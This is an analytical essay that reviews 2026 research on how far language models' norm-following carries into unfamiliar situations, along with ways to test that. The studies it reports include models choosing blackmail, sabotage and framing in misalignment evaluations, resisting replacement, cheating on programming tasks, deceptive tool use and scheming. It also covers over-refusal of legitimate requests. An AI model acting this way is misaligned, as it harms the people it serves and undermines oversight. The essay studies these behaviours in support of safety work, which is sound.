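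Another possible explanation for the improvement is that the list told the models which answers the researchers wanted. Abrams and colleagues had checked their norms with 210 people and kept only the 51 scenes in which the expected object got the most votes or tied for the most. Even in those scenes, people chose only the expected object in about half of their answers. They chose it along with other objects in another third, and left it out in the rest. Without the list, the models scored between 39 and 69 percent on the same scenes. The figures aren't strictly comparable because people could tick several objects, but they aren't evidence that the models were much worse than people at guessing which object someone meant. People would presumably have improved too if they had received the list.

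Even so, the results fit well with those of Strimling and colleagues. Models that are asked how appropriate something is draw on detailed knowledge of everyday norms. When someone just asks for a mug, models may not use that kind of knowledge until a prompt mentions it. Cartagena and Teixeira found something similar with tool calls, where a few sentences about authorisation made every model they tested more careful. The remedy can therefore be as simple as a list, though a list only helps with norms that somebody has thought to write down. The hospital, for example, could tell its model to check who is entitled to any file that identifies patients.

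### Learning a rule from being ignored

Most groups have rules of this kind and seldom explain them to newcomers. People who break them get a cold look or no reply. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) built an experiment to test whether language models have what they call normative competence, the ability to tell from interaction alone which norms a community enforces.

The community consisted of two GPT-5 nano agents that discussed 50 difficult multiple-choice questions in three rounds each. The newcomer was Gemma 3 4B, a much weaker model that scored better when it could read the others' reasoning. The two agents followed a hidden rule and shared their answers only if the newcomer's latest message followed it too. Otherwise they replied "No response." The newcomer mostly watched at first and took part more over time.

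The researchers needed rules that a model couldn't already know from its training text, so they made up 48 arbitrary ones. Thirty-eight concerned ordinary features of a message, such as containing a musical note, having exactly three paragraphs, or beginning with "Great question!" The other ten involved nonsense words, such as "plok" in place of "therefore" or "zorbax" at the start of every message. Wynn and colleagues point out that real societies also enforce many rules with no practical purpose, such as dress codes and forms of greeting.

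Some of the 48 rules require familiar phrases. One requires opening replies with "Great question!", as chatbots have done for years, and another requires the phrase "As an AI language model". But no model could have learned beforehand that this particular community required them.

In the simplest version, the newcomer received a record of its last ten discussions, including what it had written and the responses it received. It still rarely followed the rule, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30 percent. Using a version of Claude Sonnet, a far stronger model, made little difference.

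It is surprising that a strong model failed, since it doesn't seem hard to spot that every accepted message contains a musical note. The instructions may partly explain this. They told the newcomer to reason with the others and to find "constructive ways to re-establish dialogue" if the others wouldn't engage, but never mentioned that there might be a rule. A model that read this would probably try to be more polite or persuasive. If so, the newcomer didn't recognise the silence as a punishment for breaking a rule, and had no reason to look for one.

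### Help with finding the rule

Wynn and colleagues then gave the newcomer an assistant, a "normative module", that rewrote each message before it went out. They tried four designs:

- *Direct Edit* rewrote the message to resemble the community's past conversations, without ever stating a rule.
- *Infer + Edit* first wrote down the rule in a sentence or two and then applied it.
- *Contrastive* compared accepted messages with ignored ones to find what separated them.
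- *Theory of Mind* kept notes on what each of the other agents seemed to believe the rule was.

All the methods helped, though unevenly. Direct Edit, the only one that didn't involve stating the rule, did best overall, with 61 percent of messages following the rule. Infer + Edit reached 63 percent with Gemma 4 31B, but only 12 percent with GPT-5 nano and 6 percent with Qwen3 8B, presumably because a wrong guess about the rule made the later steps wrong too.

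Some kinds of rule were much easier than others:

| Kind of rule | Example | How often messages complied |
|---|---|---|
| Add a symbol or fixed phrase | Include a check mark | 61% |
| Put a nonsense word in a set place | Begin with "gramblix" | About 45% |
| Use a word at least a certain number of times | "Correct" at least twice | 42% |
| Control the whole message | Stay under 50 words | 32% |
| Replace a word with a nonsense word | "Drendal" for "and" | 30% |
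| Use a word an exact number of times | "True" exactly twice | 17% |

Much of this ranking probably reflects how hard the rules are to carry out. Language models are poor at counting their own words, so a model that had inferred the rule could still miscount and write "true" three times. Giving a model each rule outright and measuring how often it complied would show how much of the failure came from not finding the rule.

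The difficulty of a rule can't fully explain whether a model follows it. With Direct Edit on Qwen3 8B, messages began with "gramblix" 62 percent of the time when that was the rule, but with "zorbax" less than 2 percent of the time when that was the rule. The two rules differ only in the nonsense word, so a model that had worked out "start with the word that everyone else starts with" would do equally well on both.

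Wynn and colleagues' own results make it hard to fully accept their claim that the gap they found is "not merely a byproduct of insufficient prompting or scale". The modules consist largely of prompts instructing a model to match the group's way of writing or to look for a hidden rule, and those prompts greatly improved compliance. Gemma 4 31B also averaged 69 percent across the modules, about twice the average of either smaller model.

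### Copying the habits along with the rule

Following the rule doesn't prove that a model has understood it. A visitor to a restaurant might copy the other diners by reading the menu and leaving a tip, without knowing that the waiter would mind only if they skipped the tip. Wynn and colleagues tested whether models could recognize which behaviors were required by giving the community's members personal habits that nobody enforced. For example, the rule might require a smiley face, while one agent also wrote in lower case and another often used exclamation marks.

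The newcomers copied the habits as well. The better a module was at following the rule, the more it copied, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the rule. The modules also included the habits when they wrote down what they thought the rule was. In one run, the real rule was to include a lightning bolt, but the module wrote that every response must contain the lightning bolt, a star, the word "side" and the nonsense word "velmish", and made up a purpose for each. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which focus more on ignored messages, copied the habits somewhat less.

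Copying everything can be reasonable. A newcomer who doesn't know which feature matters, and who loses nothing by adding a star, is sure to satisfy the rule by including every feature. Many people do the same in their first week at a job. It is a mistake only when the copied habits have a downside.

So the researchers made the norms burdensome by limiting the newcomer to 200 words per message and giving the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or working through at least twelve numbered steps. They told both the newcomer and its module about the limit. A newcomer that understood the rule would drop the sonnet but keep a short habit like the smiley face. But accuracy and rule-following both fell steeply in nearly every combination of module and model. With Gemma 4 31B, the best of the models, both fell by more than half.

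Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying despite the penalty, using up their words on sonnets. That is likely, especially since the heaviest copiers suffered most, but it is an inference from the falling scores. Long-winded habits could also have lowered scores by burying the smiley face in so much text that the modules missed it. Counting the sonnets the newcomers wrote would show whether they kept copying.

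### How children copy

Young children also often copy the unnecessary steps an adult performs while showing them how to do something. Psychologists call this over-imitation, and a common explanation is that children see the steps as norms, things one is supposed to do. But children are selective. Wynn and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Stefanie Keupp and others in which preschoolers copied fewer unnecessary actions when copying had a material cost.

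On this evidence, preschoolers handle the drawbacks of copying better than these models did, though the comparison is a little unfair. A child can often see that a step does nothing towards the goal and is therefore the one to drop. In the models' community, even the rule did nothing to help answer the question. Neither a smiley face nor a sonnet helps solve an economics problem, so the newcomer couldn't tell them apart by their purpose.

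The newcomer did have other evidence, since both agents followed the rule but each habit belonged to only one of them. It could also have left out the star to see whether anyone replied. Wynn and colleagues suggest that future systems should reason this way, by asking whether a message would have gone unanswered without a given feature. But the newcomer's instructions didn't encourage it to experiment, and the record of ten discussions gave it little to compare.

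The newcomer that sent the messages was a 4-billion-parameter model, very small by 2026 standards. The modules ran on larger models, but the detailed results cover only Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 nano, none of which is close to the strongest models now available. Claude Sonnet appears only in the version without a module, where it had no instruction to look for a rule. A leading model told that a rule exists might do far better, which would be easy to test.

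The 48 rules also concern wording and format, not morals, which limits how much we can learn from them about a norm like confidentiality. Nobody could work out by reflection that a message should begin with "zorbax". But a model that understood why hospital staff may not open the records of patients who owe them money could apply that rule sensibly without ever having seen anyone punished for breaking it. The experiment more closely matches the ward where nurses ignore messages without a bed number, and where a model would do well to ask a nurse why nobody replies.

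## Whether training on reasons carries norms to new situations

The first premise of the script argument is that models learned good conduct from a limited range of typical situations. This limit may be permanent, so that models will behave well only in the kinds of situation their training covered, or it may be a gap in the training of particular models that better examples would close. The difference matters to the hospital, because nobody could write a training example for every errand that might reveal a diagnosis.

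Much of the evidence comes from attempts to stop models from choosing blackmail and sabotage in the agentic misalignment evaluation. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to gaps in its safety training and tried several ways of filling them, some of which worked far better than others.

### Good decisions with and without reasons

To reduce misbehaviour, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios very similar to those in its tests. The company had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios, each giving an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a rival system. It then trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which the AI behaved well. The average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22 to 15 percent.

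The company then had the model write the example responses with added instructions in its system prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and to oppose deception. It removed these instructions before training, so the model learned to respond this way without them. With the most effective set of instructions, misbehaviour fell to about 3 percent.

The AI made good decisions in both sets of examples, but it gave more reasons in the second. In one response written without the extra instructions, the AI read staff emails that proposed sabotaging a competitor and said briefly that sabotage would compromise its integrity. In a response written with the instructions, the AI faced an unfair performance measure and could have altered the data. It reasoned that this would falsify records and decided to object openly through the proper channels instead. Anthropic concluded that the reasons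 in the examples matter more than the actions.

That may be right, but the instructions also described a character. One described the model as "deeply opposed to deception", and the model then described itself in similar words. Training on such responses could teach a model to think of itself as honest, whether or not it follows the reasoning. A better comparison, modeled on the photocopier experiment, would use examples with the same decisions but a good reason, an empty reason or no reason. If empty reasons worked as well as good ones, the model would be learning from the form of the response rather than its reasoning.

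### Advice for people in a dilemma

Training on near-copies of a test makes the test less informative, because a good score may show only that the model knows that kind of scenario. Anthropic therefore also tried training on conversations in which the user, rather than the AI, faces the dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asks Claude for advice.

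In an example the company picked at random, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid wants automated defences to do more without human approval, because attackers move faster than the staff. The rule dates from an incident in which an automated response cut off 47,000 customers. Claude declines to recommend a new limit, because that decision should involve the people who run the grid, and asks why the earlier response went wrong. It then suggests automating steps that are easy to reverse and leaving the more disruptive ones to people.

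Claude produced these conversations in six steps:

1. It divided its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave, into short sections.
2. It invented situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. It drafted the prompt for each conversation.
4. It reviewed the prompt and improved it.
5. It wrote a response, with instructions to follow the constitution.
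6. It reread the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit that section better.

Training on three million tokens of this advice (tokens are the words and pieces of words that models process) cut the rate of misbehaviour to about 1 percent. Anthropic needed about 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test to get the same result. Leaving out step 4 raised the rate to 2 percent, a difference that could be due to chance, but leaving out step 6 raised it to 19 percent.

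So without the final rewrite, training on the advice hardly helped, since the model had misbehaved 22 percent of the time before this training. The unrevised responses already came from a model instructed to follow the constitution. The rewrite could have improved the advice itself, the reasons or the tone, and the experiment doesn't separate them. It does show that an example's quality can matter more than how closely it resembles the test.

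The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment than the models trained on near-copies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits this pattern. It also trained on near-copies and did well in situations like those in its training, but it misbehaved more than Opus 4.5 in very different ones. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, the first premise seems to describe Sonnet 4.5 well, and the model trained on advice much less well.

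### Documents, stories and unused tools

The advice was still in the form of chat, but Anthropic also trained models, before any chat training, on invented documents about the constitution, written like blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. A large set of these documents, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. That rate is still high, but the documents contained no examples of chat and did not target the test.

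Anthropic thinks its experimental models did more than learn to recite its constitution, because the models that remembered it better also resorted to blackmail less. However, models that had read more documents would probably do better on both measures even if neither affected the other. The company also found that reinforcement learning improved models' memory of the constitution without improving their answers to open-ended questions about values.

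About 12,000 of the stories had little to do with the test and showed characters with good "mental health", who set boundaries, handled self-criticism or stayed calm in difficult conversations. Adding these stories to the documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Anthropic doesn't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked as well. In a smaller model, the documents' advantage lasted through later reinforcement learning.

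Models improved faster when Anthropic added unused tool descriptions to their chat training, which is perhaps the best evidence that the original models relied on cues. An unused tool has no bearing on whether a request is harmful, so adding its description should help only if the model had treated the presence of tools as a sign that its chat norms no longer applied. But Anthropic also made the system prompts more varied at the same time, which may account for some of the improvement.

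### How reasons change what an example teaches

The same good behaviour can follow from several values, so a list of examples may not show which one the developer had in mind. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) studied whether explanations can make the intended value clear. A model spec, like a constitution, describes how a developer's models should behave. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model in this study is trained on invented documents about the spec.

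In their simplest experiment, they trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that attributed a set of cheese preferences to a concern for affordability, and another copy on documents that attributed the same preferences to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical chats in which an assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. Cream cheese is both cheaper and more American than Brie, so the chats fitted either explanation.

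The copies differed on subjects that the chats never mentioned. The first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Training on the documents without the cheese chats had a weaker effect. Both copies therefore learned more than the cheese preferences, which counts against the view that training on examples can teach only narrow habits. The experiment shows that a model can apply a value described in its training documents, but it doesn't show that a model can work out a value from examples alone, because the documents stated the values openly.

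Li and colleagues then applied the method to agentic misalignment. Their spec explained how fear of termination can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. After reading documents about it, the models trained on short chats that followed the spec. For comparison, other copies skipped the documents and trained on chats that included written reasoning. These are the rates of misbehaviour:

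| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor chats | 68% | 54% |
| Chats with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then chats | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the chats came close to this result alone. The chats contained no long tasks with tools, so the norm carried over to a new format. The subject was less new, since the documents discussed an AI's attitude to its own replacement and the test threatened to replace the model. Qwen3 did about as well without the documents when trained on many more chats that included reasoning, though the researchers ran that comparison only once.

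They also compared giving reasons with giving more detailed rules, using three specs that shared the same five rules. One contained little else, one explained the values behind each rule, and one divided each rule into many subrules. Explanations and subrules both reduced misbehaviour, but explanations did more to stop models from misusing a safety rule to justify causing harm. In Qwen2.5, this misuse fell from 20 percent to 2 percent with explanations and to 12 percent with subrules. In Qwen3, it fell from 6 percent to zero with explanations and to 2 percent with subrules.

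That favours training on reasons, but not by enough to dismiss rules. A spec with more subrules covers more kinds of case, like a larger collection of scripts, and it also improved behaviour in a test that the rules did not describe.

### When later examples disagree

Real training data is messier than a set of chats about cheese, and some of it will conflict with the developer's intentions. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) studies such conflicts in an invented world where an AI assigns trading crews to voyages. The AI could choose the cheapest crew or follow a "Charter" that ignores price and favours the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year.

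One copy of the model GLM-4.5-Air was first trained on 190 million tokens of text that included documents about dispatchers who follow the Charter. It was then trained on 8,192 assignments in which the Charter's choice was also the cheapest crew. When the Charter's choice was no longer the cheapest, this copy followed the Charter 90 percent of the time. A copy first trained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time. So far, these results agree with the cheese experiment.

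The researchers then replaced 164 of the assignments, 2 percent of the total, with ones that violated the Charter by choosing the cheapest crew. After this change, the first model followed the Charter only 13 percent of the time. But in conversation it still recited the Charter and expressed a preference for following rules over making a profit about as often as before.

This is less irrational than it sounds. The other 8,028 assignments could not show which policy was right, because both led to the same choice. A new clerk who had read the handbook, then watched colleagues pick the cheapest crew in all 164 cases where it mattered, might also conclude that nobody follows the handbook. In Bicchieri's terms, the clerk would have lost the empirical expectation that supports the norm. But the clerk would then be unlikely to keep claiming to put the rules first. The worry for the hospital is that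 a few records of staff sending out patient lists without checking could outweigh a great deal of text about confidentiality.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether models follow rules that are described in documents but absent from the fine-tuning examples. The examples covered five of the Charter's seven clauses, and the models learned those fully. For the other two, the documents about the Charter raised compliance from 19 to 53 percent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 percent in Gemma 3 27B. The gain was smaller when the documents described those two clauses without showing anyone applying them.

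In another experiment, models read about an invented version of Python with odd rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons. Training the models on examples of four rules made them follow the other four less. They seem to have learned that code in this language looks like the examples, which is close to what the script hypothesis predicts.

However, these rules are a poor test of reasoning. Someone who cares about fairness could guess that the crew with the fewest voyages should go first, but not that the last tie-breaker is the crew's registry rank, and no principle leads to double semicolons. The experiments therefore test whether models apply rules they have read about, more than whether they understand the reasons for those rules. The researchers also ran most versions only once and acknowledge that AI companies may have better methods.

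Other results are mixed too. Baines and colleagues cite a finding by Tomek Korbak and others at OpenAI that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear when models later learned to reason at length. In Baines and colleagues' own experiments, a Gemma 4 model that reasoned before choosing often discussed the Charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, then picked the cheapest crew anyway.

### Rewarding traits

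Developers can also reward good behaviour directly. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about serious risks. They generated conversations that called for these traits in 12 fields, from medicine to creative writing. In one conversation, a director wants the lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter for a VIP visit in 50 minutes, which would mean changing the robots' software while they work. A good answer avoids updating the whole fleet just for appearances, and explains when to abandon the change and how to undo it.

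These conversations made up 5 percent of one model's reinforcement learning data. A comparison model was trained with the same computing power on ordinary data alone. The model trained on traits did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations of alignment, safety and health, with a mean improvement of 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 of them, and the model did significantly worse on three.

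When the researchers used only health conversations for the 5 percent, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations that had nothing to do with health. In one, which gave the model programming tasks it could pass only by cheating, the score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. As a control, the researchers used conversations from all the fields but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. This produced no significant improvement on the ten evaluations reported. The benefit therefore came from what the researchers rewarded, not just from the subjects of the conversations.

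The model trained on traits also refused more often. Its refusals rose from 13.2 to 23.9 percent on alignment evaluations and from 1.5 to 2.7 percent in everyday chats. To check whether refusals explained the better scores, Jagadeesh and colleagues looked at cases where neither model had refused. The model trained on traits still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, but seven of those measured the trained traits themselves. The results for some of the others vary a great deal:

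| Evaluation | Refusals, comparison model | Refusals, model trained on traits | Gain in score when neither refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on impossible programming tasks | 3.4% | 1.7% | +0.218 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 7.0% | 40.0% | +0.126 |
| Deceptive tool use | 14.5% | 30.6% | +0.072 |
| Scheming | 27.3% | 37.4% | +0.002 |
| Deception in the model's reasoning | 11.5% | 17.7% | −0.003 |

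The model cheated less on programming tasks without refusing more, which is good evidence that more than caution carried over. On scheming and deceptive reasoning, however, almost all of the benefit disappears when refusals are excluded. Some of those refusals were surely appropriate, but a model can refuse more often without understanding a norm any better.

Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real use, and the model improved on 14 of them. The mean improvement on these 16 was 3.6 points, compared with an implied mean of about 11.5 on the other 37. The model may have had less room to improve on ordinary requests, or it may behave better when a prompt looks like a test. Even so, the gains on real requests make it unlikely that the model only learned to recognise tests.

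The traits also seem to have held up better under later training than the Charter did. When the researchers trained models to give bad medical advice, the model trained on traits lost 0.08 points on a general test of misalignment, while a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning lost 0.36. This comparison is weak because any reinforcement learning might make behaviour harder to change.

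### One tendency or many habits

If a model had a single underlying tendency to behave well, models that did well on one alignment evaluation should usually do well on others. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this with 13 OpenAI models and 33 evaluations. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if two evaluations rank the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if they are reversed.

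The mean correlation between evaluations was 0.107, whereas chance alone would usually produce a value between −0.019 and 0.029. The evaluations therefore have something in common, but a model's rank on one accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation in its rank on another. Adjusting for the models' general ability lowered the mean correlation to 0.063. Even two evaluations of cheating for rewards did not correlate strongly with each other.

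Other calculations give more support to the idea of a common tendency. The single best summary score accounted for 28.2 percent of the variation across the evaluations, compared with 15.3 to 20.8 percent by chance. A summary of all the evaluations except one also predicted how the models ranked on the remaining one, with a mean correlation of 0.288. This correlation is modest, and it comes from only 13 models, all made by one company.

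The weak correlations suggest that good behaviour may consist largely of separate habits, such as admitting uncertainty or not flattering users. But they don't contradict the training results. Strength and endurance may be almost unrelated among professional athletes, because weightlifters and marathon runners train differently, yet an unfit person who takes up rowing will gain both. Released models also differ in many parts of their training, which could hide a common tendency, and unreliable scores weaken the correlations further.

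The training results also don't establish a common tendency. The fifteen traits cover much of what the 53 evaluations measure, so the training could have improved many separate habits at once. Training on health conversations limited the subject matter, but rewarding honesty about medicine could plausibly teach a habit of honesty that also applies to code. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a norm can carry over to new subjects than that learning one norm improves behaviour on a different one.

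### Principles, character or broader scripts

The first premise, at least in its simple form, does not describe a permanent limit. Training on three million tokens of chat advice changed what a model did with tools, and rewards in health conversations reduced cheating on programming tasks. It is less clear what those models learned.

The models may have learned broader scripts. In both the advice conversations and the blackmail scenario, someone could reach a goal by breaking a rule and has to decide whether to do so. The model that weighed five options before it accepted being wiped had trained on this advice, and it assessed the options much as an adviser would. A script for handling tempting shortcuts could cover both situations. It would help less in the newsletter case, where the administrator isn't tempted to break a rule and hasn't noticed that one applies.

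A stronger character would explain why stories about calm, kind AIs reduced blackmail, and why it helped to train on responses in which the model described itself as honest. It would also fit the way the improvement carried over from health to programming, since an honest assistant should be honest in both. The low correlations count somewhat against this explanation. So does the GLM model, which professed loyalty to the Charter but chose the cheapest crew, because a character that shows only in conversation would not protect the mailing list.

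The explanation based on principles makes the most demanding prediction, that a model will change its behaviour when the facts behind a reason change. Most of these experiments could not show this, because they measured how often models misbehaved, and extra caution also reduces that. A model that never sent patient lists to anyone would get a perfect score on leaks, but it would also refuse to send a clinic's list to a properly authorised printer. After Li and colleagues added explanations, models twisted fewer rules. This is better evidence because it concerns how models used their reasons and not just what they did.

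The three explanations also become harder to tell apart as a script gets broader. A script that applied whenever someone without a right to medical information would receive it, in any format or wording, would have the same effect as the norm. The script hypothesis would then no longer predict that models fail in unfamiliar situations.

### OpenAI's revised Model Spec

OpenAI has also put more weight on judgement in unfamiliar cases. On October 29, 2026, it reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't address the situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports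 that "care" includes following relevant social and professional norms, which surely include medical confidentiality.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the Spec's warning that a model that follows instructions only literally is least useful "in the cases its users or governors did not fully anticipate", while one that acts on its own guess about people's wishes takes the decision away from them. The Spec therefore tells models to point out consequences that people may have overlooked and leave the choice to them. For the newsletter, this suggests telling the administrator that the list reveals diagnoses and asking whether the firm may have it.

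A better document does not by itself produce a better model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec and is testing new training methods to teach the values.

Mowshowitz thinks the revision changed less than the new structure suggests. He describes the five values as principles and rules of action, whereas Claude's constitution emphasizes character. He also objects that in many of the new examples, several considerations support the same answer, so the examples don't show a model what to do in hard cases. The Charter experiment suggests why this might matter. Its ambiguous assignments couldn't teach a model whether to follow the Charter or the price, because both gave the same answer. An example in which a suspicious stranger asks for a diagnosis has the same problem, since a model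 can get it right by reacting to the stranger or by protecting the patient. A model could learn the difference from an example in which a colleague makes an ordinary request that would disclose the same diagnosis.

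## How to test a norm outside its familiar settings

If a model can get an example right for the wrong reason, the example is poor for both testing and teaching. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026) calls this difficulty the facsimile problem. A model might give a good answer to a moral question by weighing the considerations that matter, or by imitating training text in which people weighed them.

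A paper in *Nature* distinguishes moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) notes that competence often explains performance in people, but that inferring competence from performance is unsafe for language models. A student who handles a new ethical problem well has probably understood something, but a model may have already read the problem, the usual answer and commentary on both.

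The script hypothesis is a similar but narrower suspicion. It is easier to test because researchers can vary cues separately from the facts that matter to the norm, without first settling what moral understanding is.

### Questions that an imitator would get wrong

Haas and colleagues recommend adversarial tests, which use new questions that a model is likely to get wrong if it relies on surface patterns. In one of their examples, a man's father donates sperm so that the man and his wife can have a child. The child is biologically the man's half-brother, so the case resembles incest, although nothing incestuous has happened.

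*Moral evaluations*, a set of Stanford teaching slides by Moore and Gottlieb, turns a similar case into a matched pair. In one version, the father insists on sex with his son's wife and asks her to hide it. In the other, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic, and everyone involved knows and consents. A model that reacts only to the family relationships would condemn both. But the second version contains reassuring words such as "consent", so a model could tell the two apart by vocabulary alone. Ruling that out requires many pairs in which the vocabulary varies independently of the facts.

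Joshua May, who co-wrote the paper, told UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service, that the proposal also calls for repeating each question in different formats, because models have given opposite answers to multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question. Researchers should also vary both relevant and irrelevant details. Deceiving a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it keeps a surprise party secret, whereas the day of the week makes no difference. A model must change its answer when a relevant detail changes, because one that always gave the same answer would pass every test that varied only irrelevant details.

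Norms also differ between cultures, which Haas and colleagues treat as a separate problem. This problem is less serious for patient confidentiality, where the law and the hospital's rules set the standard, than for a norm like politeness.

Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), including Haas, ran an experiment along these lines in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*. They simulated 48,000 conversations in which a user asked one of four leading models for advice about a dilemma, giving one reason for an action and one against. In some conversations the user then talked about the weather, and in others the user mentioned a new constraint that counted against the model's advice. For example, after the model advised exposing a resort's unethical practices, the user might reply that there was no WiFi and that they were leaving in two hours.

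Another model rated each piece of advice from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it"). As expected of a model that responds to reasons, talk about the weather had no effect, while relevant constraints moved the average rating by as much as 0.66. But swapping the order of the two original reasons reversed the recommendation in 13 to 22 percent of cases, depending on the model, mostly in favour of whichever reason came last. Three of the models also shifted slightly towards the user's stated view. Claude Opus 4.6 did not, but it was also the least responsive to relevant constraints.

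The order effect counts against the models a little less than it first appears to, because a person who raises an objection late in a conversation may be signalling that it matters to them. The weather result is also weaker evidence than it looks. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* that stability under a distraction is evidence of robustness only if the distraction could plausibly have changed the answer. They used stronger distractions, including emotional stories placed before the case and irrelevant details that would matter morally in other circumstances. Eight models still listed much the same morally relevant features, although the number of features they listed changed.

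That is more encouraging than the earlier finding that models overlooked important details in cluttered stories about cat rescuers and other people. However, the newer method compares a model's answers only with its own answers to the uncluttered case, so a model that missed the same fact both times would look stable.

### Crossing cues with facts

A better test of the script hypothesis varies the facts and the cues independently. For example, when the hospital administrator asks the model to send the diabetes clinic's mailing list to a printing firm, the fact relevant to the norm is whether the firm has a right to the list, which the model can check in a contract file. The cue is the email's wording, which calls the same list either "sensitive patient data" or "the newsletter addresses".

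Suppose a researcher writes 100 such requests, each in all four versions, and counts how often a model refuses. These results are invented:

| Wording of the email | Firm has no right to the list | Firm has a right to the list |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 95% refused | 40% refused |
| Plain | 50% refused | 2% refused |

The average effect of the facts is the difference between the columns, averaged over the two rows. The average effect of the cues is the difference between the rows, averaged over the two columns:

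effect of facts = [(95 − 40) + (50 − 2)] / 2 = 51.5 points

effect of cues = [(95 − 50) + (40 − 2)] / 2 = 41.5 points

Both effects have the same standard error. With *p* as the proportion refused in each cell and *n* as the 100 cases in it, the formula is:

SE = ½ √( Σ *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ) = ½ √(0.557 / 100) ≈ 0.037

That is about 3.7 points, so neither effect could plausibly be chance. It is less clear that the facts matter more than the cues. The gap between the two effects is 10 points (50 percent refused with facts only minus 40 percent with cues only), with a standard error of about 7 points. The researcher would need around 400 cases per cell to be reasonably sure of a difference this size.

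It helps to compare the invented model with some extreme ones:

| Model | Both | Cues only | Facts only | Neither | Effect of facts | Effect of cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure script-follower | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Pure norm-tracker | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Refuses if either is present | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Refuses only if both are present | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
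| The invented model | 95 | 40 | 50 | 2 | 51.5 | 41.5 |

A model that refuses when either the facts or the cues are present has the same average effects as one that refuses only when both are present. But the first would protect every patient, while the second would send out every list requested in plain wording, so the averages can't replace the refusal rates in the four cells. The most important rate for the hospital is the 50 percent refused with facts only, because it means half of the improper but innocent-looking requests would succeed. With cues only, the model refused 40 percent of requests, which would block staff whose requests are legitimate.

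Most existing tests cover only part of this table. Over-refusal benchmarks mostly use harmless requests that contain alarming words, and conditioned divergence covers only harmful requests. The AgentBoundary tasks come closest to covering the whole table, because they vary both how risky a task looks and whether it is permitted.

The standard errors are correct only if the 100 cases are independent. If the researcher wrote ten requests and reworded each one ten times, a model would probably treat the rewordings of each request alike. With a correlation of 0.5 within each group of ten, the standard error would rise from 3.7 to almost 9 points. Running the same request repeatedly improves the estimate for that request but does little to improve estimates for others.

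Asking a model why it refused is not a substitute for testing it. *Why Did My Model Do That?* studied a scenario in which a model sometimes reported a company's conduct to outsiders, and removed one element of the scenario at a time. Removing the ethical content changed the model's behaviour most, although ethics was not the motive the model cited most often. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) proposes challenging each step of a model's argument, on the theory that imitated reasoning will fail under such questioning. This could expose bad arguments, but a model might also argue well for a decision it made for other reasons.

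### Changing one kind of unfamiliarity at a time

A single table describes a model's behaviour in one setting. To find out whether a norm holds elsewhere, researchers can repeat all four versions while making one aspect of the setting gradually less familiar. For the format, the steps might be:

1. The administrator asks in a chat whether the list can go to the printer.
2. The administrator asks the model to write an email to the printer that includes the list.
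3. The administrator asks the model to send the list with a tool call.
4. Another program requests the list, and no person takes part.

The list, the contract and the norm stay the same. A separate series would change the subject from diagnoses to prescriptions and then to taxi bookings. Researchers can then combine the two series, for example by having a program request the taxi records.

These steps are ordered by how unusual they seem to people, but a model's training may give a different order. A developer can check by counting the training examples that resemble each step. Outsiders can do so only for models with public training data, such as OLMo 3. Different kinds of unfamiliarity also have no common scale, so distance from training is meaningful mainly within one series. It makes little sense, for example, to ask whether a tool call is "further" from training than a taxi booking.

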